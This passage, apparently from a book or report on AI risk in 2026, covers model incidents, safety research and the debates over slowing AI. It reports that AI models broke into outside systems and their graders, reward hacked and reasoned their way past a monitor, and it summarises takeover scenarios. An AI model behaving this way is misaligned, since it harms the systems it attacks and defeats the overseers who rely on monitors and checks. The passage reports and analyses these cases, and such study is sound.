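The software maintainer would have been no safer with a model whose concern lapses under pressure than with one that never had any, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the problem. The unreleased model, for example, readily abandoned its task once it had an acceptable way out. When the researchers told it that it could give up without penalty if the test had broken, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. Anthropic also found no sign in any of the cases of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation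 between models, or attempts to hide what they had done. A system would need at least some of these to take over the world.

Biased reasoning creates a separate danger, because developers read a model's reasoning to catch it misbehaving. Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors, another AI model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

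### Training that changed the behaviour

Anthropic could not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did, but it now says it was a mistake to leave out training exercises designed to teach the model when to stop. In one such exercise, the researchers made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with these exercises and one without. It worried that the exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one.

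In a later experiment, the researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from an earlier stage with a wider range of such exercises. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the model Anthropic released, and 2.8 in the version trained on the wider range. A modest change produced a substantial improvement, which is evidence against the idea that nothing can make these systems more careful. The episode also illustrates the commercial pressure that Yudkowsky predicted, since people preferred the model that was less inclined to stop.

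Training can also make models behave worse. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the situation in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it on tasks that encouraged reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score instead of doing it properly).

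The most hopeful result came a little earlier, in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to improve older Claude models by teaching them reasons for behaving well. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted oneself. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

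That is what one would expect if a model can learn either a principle or a set of answers. But Mythos 5 came out the following month, so either Anthropic had not given it enough of this kind of training, or the training did not carry over to a long hacking task. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over surprisingly far, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

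The better behaviour of newer models is also hard to interpret because they are more likely to suspect that somebody is testing them, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may or may not behave well otherwise. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures for the still newer Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal workings linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The blogger complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Until somebody does, it remains possible that part of the apparent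 improvement in alignment is an improvement in spotting tests.

### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Companies train language models on text from the internet, which includes decades of writing about machines that turn on their makers. A model acting as an AI assistant might draw on that writing to work out how an AI behaves. Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, proposed this hypothesis in 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment". If he is right, people who warn about hostile AI are helping to teach models to be hostile, and fear would damage safety even if it affected no human reader. Turner's hypothesis requires only that machines imitate what they read, whereas Singularity Utopia's 2014 version depended on machines wanting their freedom.

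Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by the standards of leading companies. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most documents about AI, along with unflattering mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and repeated other documents to replace them. This affected about 9% of the main training text. The third and fourth models learned from the ordinary text plus artificial news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems facing important decisions and choosing badly in the third model's set but well in the fourth's.

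The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 multiple-choice questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would give an AI system something useful for many goals, such as more resources or protection from being switched off. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover.

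| Training text | Bad choices on questions that the added documents covered | Bad choices on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

This gives Turner's hypothesis some support, but less than its name suggests. A model choosing at random between two options would make the bad choice half the time, and the model with extra stories of bad AI did so about as often. On questions that its documents didn't cover, those stories made no difference. Good stories had a far larger effect, which extended to questions that the documents didn't cover.

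The filtered model made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one, so existing writing about AI does seem to do some harm. The experiment does not show which writing is responsible, because the filter removed newspaper reports and film plots as well as essays on extinction. To find out whether warnings are responsible, researchers would need to run another experiment that removes only the warnings.

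### What survived later training

Before companies release a model, they train it further with methods such as human feedback, so Tice and colleagues put all four models through a similar process. The benefit of good stories lasted through this further training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good stories made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

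The harm from bad stories did not last in the main experiment, and the model trained on them ended up making fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, much as it is easier to teach someone to avoid a mistake they can recognise. But when the researchers added bad stories only towards the end of the original training, some of the harm remained.

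These models were too small to carry out a long task, let alone the attacks of July 2026. Choosing an answer to a written question is also much easier than stopping halfway through a job, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that gap in far more capable models. The later training was also simpler than what leading companies use. It left out training in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and earns rewards for success. Anthropic suspects that this kind of training encourages recklessness.

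The July incidents offer little evidence that Mythos 5 was acting out a story about a hostile machine. Its reasoning reads like that of a contestant determined to win. The extensive practice such models get in simulated environments is a more likely influence. In about one in 4,000 of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or program it was using was fake, which was true in training.

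### Fewer warnings, filtered data or better stories

Writing less about the danger looks like a futile response to self-fulfilling misalignment, given the amount of text involved. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of stories about AI behaving badly to the main stage of training. That is roughly 750,000 essays of 5,000 words each, and it raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on some questions and not at all on others. A well-known essay may have more influence than its length suggests, because people copy and discuss it, but one worried author's silence would make no measurable difference. The old essays and films would still be there, and the public would lose a source of information about a risk to themselves.

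Filtering puts the burden on the companies instead, which can remove documents from the training text while leaving them on the internet. But a filter broad enough to catch most of the harmful material also removes much of what a model needs to know about AI, and in the experiment filtering worked much less well than adding good stories. Combining the two worked about as well as adding good stories alone. Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrow filters, which could remove, for example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model work out when somebody is watching.

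Adding good stories looks like the most practical remedy. The researchers got most of the benefit even when they added the stories only in the last tenth of the original training, so a company could try this on a partly built model. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. That is a small drop, although Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that companies notice even small losses in usefulness. Researchers have also found that later training on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make a model misbehave much more widely, and good stories did not prevent this.

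The stories don't have to avoid the subject of danger either. In many of those that Tice and colleagues used, the AI system considers the harmful action, sees what it would gain, and decides against it. A model that had never read about such temptations might not recognise one. Someone also has to describe the dangers before anyone can write such stories, and the researchers drew their test questions from essays, interviews and textbooks that warn about them.

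## Warnings, polls and the call to slow down, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a New York Times columnist that he had read a forecast in which AI might wipe out humanity by 2030. The columnist asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep developing it. Sixteen months later the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and Vance and President Trump had to answer them in public.

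### Three warnings of 2025

The forecast was *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published that April. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached superhuman AI. The blogger Scott Alexander helped turn the group's forecasts into a story.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up AI research, and each generation of systems helps to build the next. In late 2027, employees find signs that their best model has been deceiving them. The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps going because it fears China, and by 2030 its AI systems, which are indifferent to people rather than hostile, see them as an obstacle and kill them with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and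 keeps control, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

The detail makes the story vivid but also less likely to come true as written. If a plot has twenty steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has a 12% chance. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered the story as an illustration, and some of them expected superhuman AI to take longer. It helps readers see how a disaster could unfold, but does little to help them judge how probable one is.

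In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They propose an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor any group of computers more powerful than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Supporters of such treaties admit that the world would lose some of AI's benefits and the United States would lose its lead.

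In October the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, issued a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry, but no head of a leading AI company.

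The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The new statement set conditions for ending a ban instead of a date, which makes sense if nobody knows how long the research will take, but it named no one to judge whether the conditions had been met or to enforce the ban. It therefore gave readers little reason to think the ban would work, and the experiments on fear appeals suggest that having such a reason matters.

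### Danger without doomerism

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei criticised "doomerism", a hostile label for the view that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Many of the people given this label reject it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

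He also objected to what followed, when people talked about AI's opportunities and ignored its threats. He wrote that the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and that people were considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. He thought the instrumental convergence argument for indifference contained too many hidden assumptions to prove that AI would seek power, but that AI systems were unpredictable enough to need serious precautions.

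A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can reject the claim that everyone will die and still want urgent action. But headlines rarely include both points, and a reader who remembers only one will be either reassured or frightened.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of legislators to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

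In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that no single company or country could slow the research alone.

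Preparing to slow down is much easier to agree on than slowing down, which may be why so many signed. In the weeks that followed, more came out about how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and that it noticed this only after the break-in. He thought the news had left many people far more alarmed.

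### A resignation and an estimate

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

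Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it a sham. Researchers could see the hazards clearly, but they carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Sam Altman had given the same belief about competitors as a reason to found OpenAI in 2015.

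The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year if spread evenly. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement with no calculation that others can check, and someone who works on a danger every day may overrate it. His other statement is harder to dismiss, because the head of alignment science at a company is well placed to know whether it has a plan,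 and he had no obvious reason to make Anthropic look bad.

### The plan to pace the frontier

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, the process I. J. Good described in 1965. He warned that, if unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

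His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The models had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", he wrote, in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. They had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

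The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models, as well as the finished models. Amodei's example of a suitable organisation was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He committed Anthropic to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
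2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have. It does not require halting training or technical progress. He believed that even one or two extra years of alignment research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

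He also wrote that progress would "still seem fast", but gaining that much time could require slowing down sharply. Suppose models would reach a critical level in 12 months at the present rate. To gain one extra year, developers would have to average half the present speed, and to gain two they would have to average a third. If the critical level were only six months away, they would have to slow to a third of the present speed to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two. Evaluators make it possible to verify such a slowdown, but the extra time has to come from the second and third steps, over which Anthropic has much less control.

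Amodei had not supported the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and he still thought it had made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act in the world. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research but a less convincing one about politics, since governments could have used the time to write laws and set up inspections. Amodei himself counts more time for public debate among the benefits of pacing now.

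### Who agreed, and who would check

Altman and Elon Musk both backed the essay within days. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Google leaders among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Altman called AI development "walking a narrow middle path" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). The following Tuesday, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, gave the opposite advice at a conference in San Francisco: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays the exchange from the Guardian.

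In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political writer Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote and that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objected to letting companies police themselves. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose ruinous fines.

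Karpf then asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the company's backers pay evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf expected a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's misleading accounts before it collapsed in 2001. He also cited the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

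Karpf's argument about salaries is a little too broad, because it would also apply to government bank supervisors, who earn less than bankers and some of whom later work for banks. Their legal power distinguishes them. An evaluator whom a company can't dismiss, and who can publish a finding without its permission, is useful even on a modest salary, but a well-paid evaluator with neither protection can be useless in a crisis. Karpf also gives Amodei too little credit for asking governments to make the first step compulsory, though he has reason to be wary of rules that copy what Anthropic already does. He preferred the approach of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could do much more with its existing powers.

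### What the public wanted

Three polls appeared within a month of Amodei's essay. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included the most direct question about extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Poll and date of publication | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
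| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Concern "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Same poll | The greater concern | "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" 52%, "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" 33% |
| Same poll | Requiring independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
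| Same poll | What American AI companies should do | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC in Fortune, 8 October | The speed of AI's development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |

The headline figure of 73% includes people who were only "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. They may have thought it very unlikely, so the figure does not show how many Americans expected machines to kill everyone. The question also did not specify how AI might threaten survival, so a terrorist using AI to design a virus would count. When the pollsters made people choose, only a third were more worried about AI agents acting on their own, which is much closer to the scenario of an indifferent superintelligence.

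CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, similarly reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. A slowdown is roughly what Amodei proposed, and much less than the ban the October 2025 signatories wanted.

Earlier polls make it doubtful that the September warnings produced these results. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In Quinnipiac's poll three years later, 77% wanted to slow down or stop. The wording differed, so the five-point gap may not reflect a change in opinion. But a large majority already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, before most people had used it at work or heard of Coxon.

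Worry about extinction may have grown more. In April 2023 YouGov found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. The later figure is 73%, but that question used the phrase "could potentially threaten", which is a much lower bar than causing the end. Without the same question in both years, nobody can tell how much of the rise is real.

In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026. The pollsters noted that the September figure was little changed from March, so most of the rise came before the summer's break-ins and the September warnings. Those events might still have raised fears of extinction, which this question doesn't measure.

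The AP-NORC poll also found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was that important. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more worried than those over 60.

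Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That makes it less clear that warnings from Amodei, Altman and Musk persuaded the public. People may have agreed with them about the danger but doubted that they should be in charge of dealing with it, which is close to what Karpf thought.

### What researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of experts, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. These beliefs are compatible, because someone who expects a good outcome can still worry about a 10% chance of extinction.

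Hubinger's estimate is higher than the median answers in a survey by Grace and colleagues. They asked one group for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, and asked another group for the probability of this happening within 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups. Hubinger put the probability of extinction alone at more than 10% within 10 years.

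A third group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same outcomes, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming the cause probably made it easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double experts' median estimate, the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

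In the previous survey, in 2022, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, they gave even odds that this would happen by 2047. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction stayed about the same, so faster progress did not make the typical researcher more pessimistic, at least that year. But only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and they answered long before the events of 2026.

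### Trump and Vance respond

Reporters asked Trump about calls for an AI slowdown on 13 September, while he was in Doonbeg, Ireland. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (MPR News, 2026) reports that he thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. He also argued that whoever won with AI would win, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day, he insisted that he was not playing down the risk.

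On 15 September, Vance called the companies' request for regulation a "Trojan horse" and told Americans that they "should not be scared", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), reports that in the same answer he accepted that AI brings risks as well as benefits and wanted any regulation to be careful. He found it strange, though, that the industry's leading companies were pleading for it.

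Vance and Karpf both distrusted the companies, but Karpf wanted the government to write tougher rules without their help, while Vance took their enthusiasm for rules as a reason to hesitate. Even if the companies do want rules that suit them, hesitating may also benefit them because it leaves them with no rules.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company should monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should check it again, and independent members of the company's board should receive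 the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but the accord sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to attack outside systems. An internal team and a board committee are supposed to catch such problems, but they can succeed only if executives listen to them.

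The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Since "super intelligence" now officially includes ordinary software such as spam filters, officials who want to warn about machines that surpass every human being will need another term.

Amodei's third step fared worst. Three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected the idea despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later applauded. A hotline doesn't commit either side to slowing down, but officials who have used one for small accidents may find it easier to talk about larger ones.

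### A lawsuit and three bills

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one.

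The suit exposes a difficulty in the second step. Antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a promise to delay better models looks like such an agreement, whatever the motive. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If Congress set the limits, much of the problem would disappear, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement.

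In November, Amodei (2026) outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who had already begun work at Anthropic. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would pace the most advanced development more generally. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

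He also objected to treating the risk as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build AI and how well they govern it. If so, an estimate like Hubinger's is partly a forecast of human behaviour, and a warning that changed that behaviour enough would make the estimate wrong. Amodei also conceded that his own strategy speeds the field up, because Anthropic can set an example more effectively when it leads, and leading makes the whole field move faster.

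By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest, as it would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

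The SAFE AI Act would meet Karpf's main objection, since its evaluators would have legal backing. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. Amodei feared a group of AI agents that could take over the internet by September 2027 at the latest.

None of the three proposals had become law by early December. In September, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared the chance to regulate would be lost before the midterm elections. Democrats attacked the administration over AI during the campaign, and they won. But data centres and jobs were also issues in those races, so the result doesn't show that fear of extinction changed many votes.

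### Handing over decisions

In late November the companies' leaders quarrelled over a different way of losing control, in which people hand it to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026). He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

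The idea was not new. Ben Goertzel's Nanny AI and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would both have put a machine in charge of a great deal, but hardly anyone outside their circle noticed. By 2026, the head of a company had to deny an accusation of supporting the idea.

Most warnings about a negative Singularity describe machines that take control against people's will. If people instead handed over their decisions one at a time because a machine made each decision better, it would not need to attack anyone, and a test for hostile behaviour would not detect a problem. This might turn out well if the machine cared about people and they could take the decisions back. If the machine was indifferent, people would have given up the strength and usefulness that had kept them safe.

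Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction, though clear for a single car, is less clear for a system that sets the routes and speeds of every car in a city, decides which streets stay quiet, and does this so well that the city council stops voting on traffic.

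## The dispute over doomerism in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, with money at stake. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had helped write *AI 2027*, complained that Pinker had called people worried about AI paranoid and had spread the idea that they feared it only because they were male.

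Pinker replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In the subtitle, he granted that AI's dangers are real but suggested that doomerism may be counterproductive. He apologised for any offence and said that he had criticised ideas, never Alexander himself. He declined to debate because he thinks debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He stood by his view that most disaster scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns people into paperclips.

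In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), published on 6 October, Alexander agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, though he had proposed one. He called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, then went through his arguments. Pinker responded on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay of about fifty pages.

Despite the insults, Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, as Hollis Robbins noted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a piece written in the novelist's voice. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they do, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. They disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone and whether warning people about it helps.

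### Five claims that people run together

Many other people joined the dispute that autumn. Critics of the warnings often moved from one complaint to another as if they were the same, though someone can accept some of them and reject the rest. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, argued in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that AI will not exterminate the human race, but that fear of extinction may help the movement against big technology companies.

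| Claim about the fear | If the danger is real | If the danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| It is unfounded | False, although some arguments for the danger may still be bad | True |
| It makes people fatalistic | Could be true, and people would give up on something they might have prevented | Could be true, and people would despair for nothing |
| It distracts from other harms | Could be true, because attention to one real danger can cost attention to another | Could be true, unless the alarm also makes people look harder at other harms |
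| It serves AI companies | Could be true, because an accurate warning can also be profitable | Could be true |
| It costs safety researchers credibility | Could be true, and people might then ignore them when it matters | Could be true, and they would deserve it |

### Pinker's four arguments

Pinker's case against the scenario rests on four main arguments that go back to his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

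One is about what intelligence is. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale that runs from animals through dull and clever people to AI and finally omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. In that sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but knows of no good reason for it to stop just short of the human level.

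He also points to Pinker's record. In 2022 the two men exchanged emails about GPT-3 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), Aaronson recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to manage this and Pinker guessed they would not, but GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

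Alexander adds that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. He says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

The comparison between generations of models is weaker evidence than it looks. Children with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. Each generation of models likewise gets more computing power and training text, so all its scores might rise together even if the abilities were unrelated. Researchers could better test for a link by training a model hard on one skill and checking whether it improved at others. But Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on the result, since it requires only that machines keep improving at the abilities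 they would need to override people.

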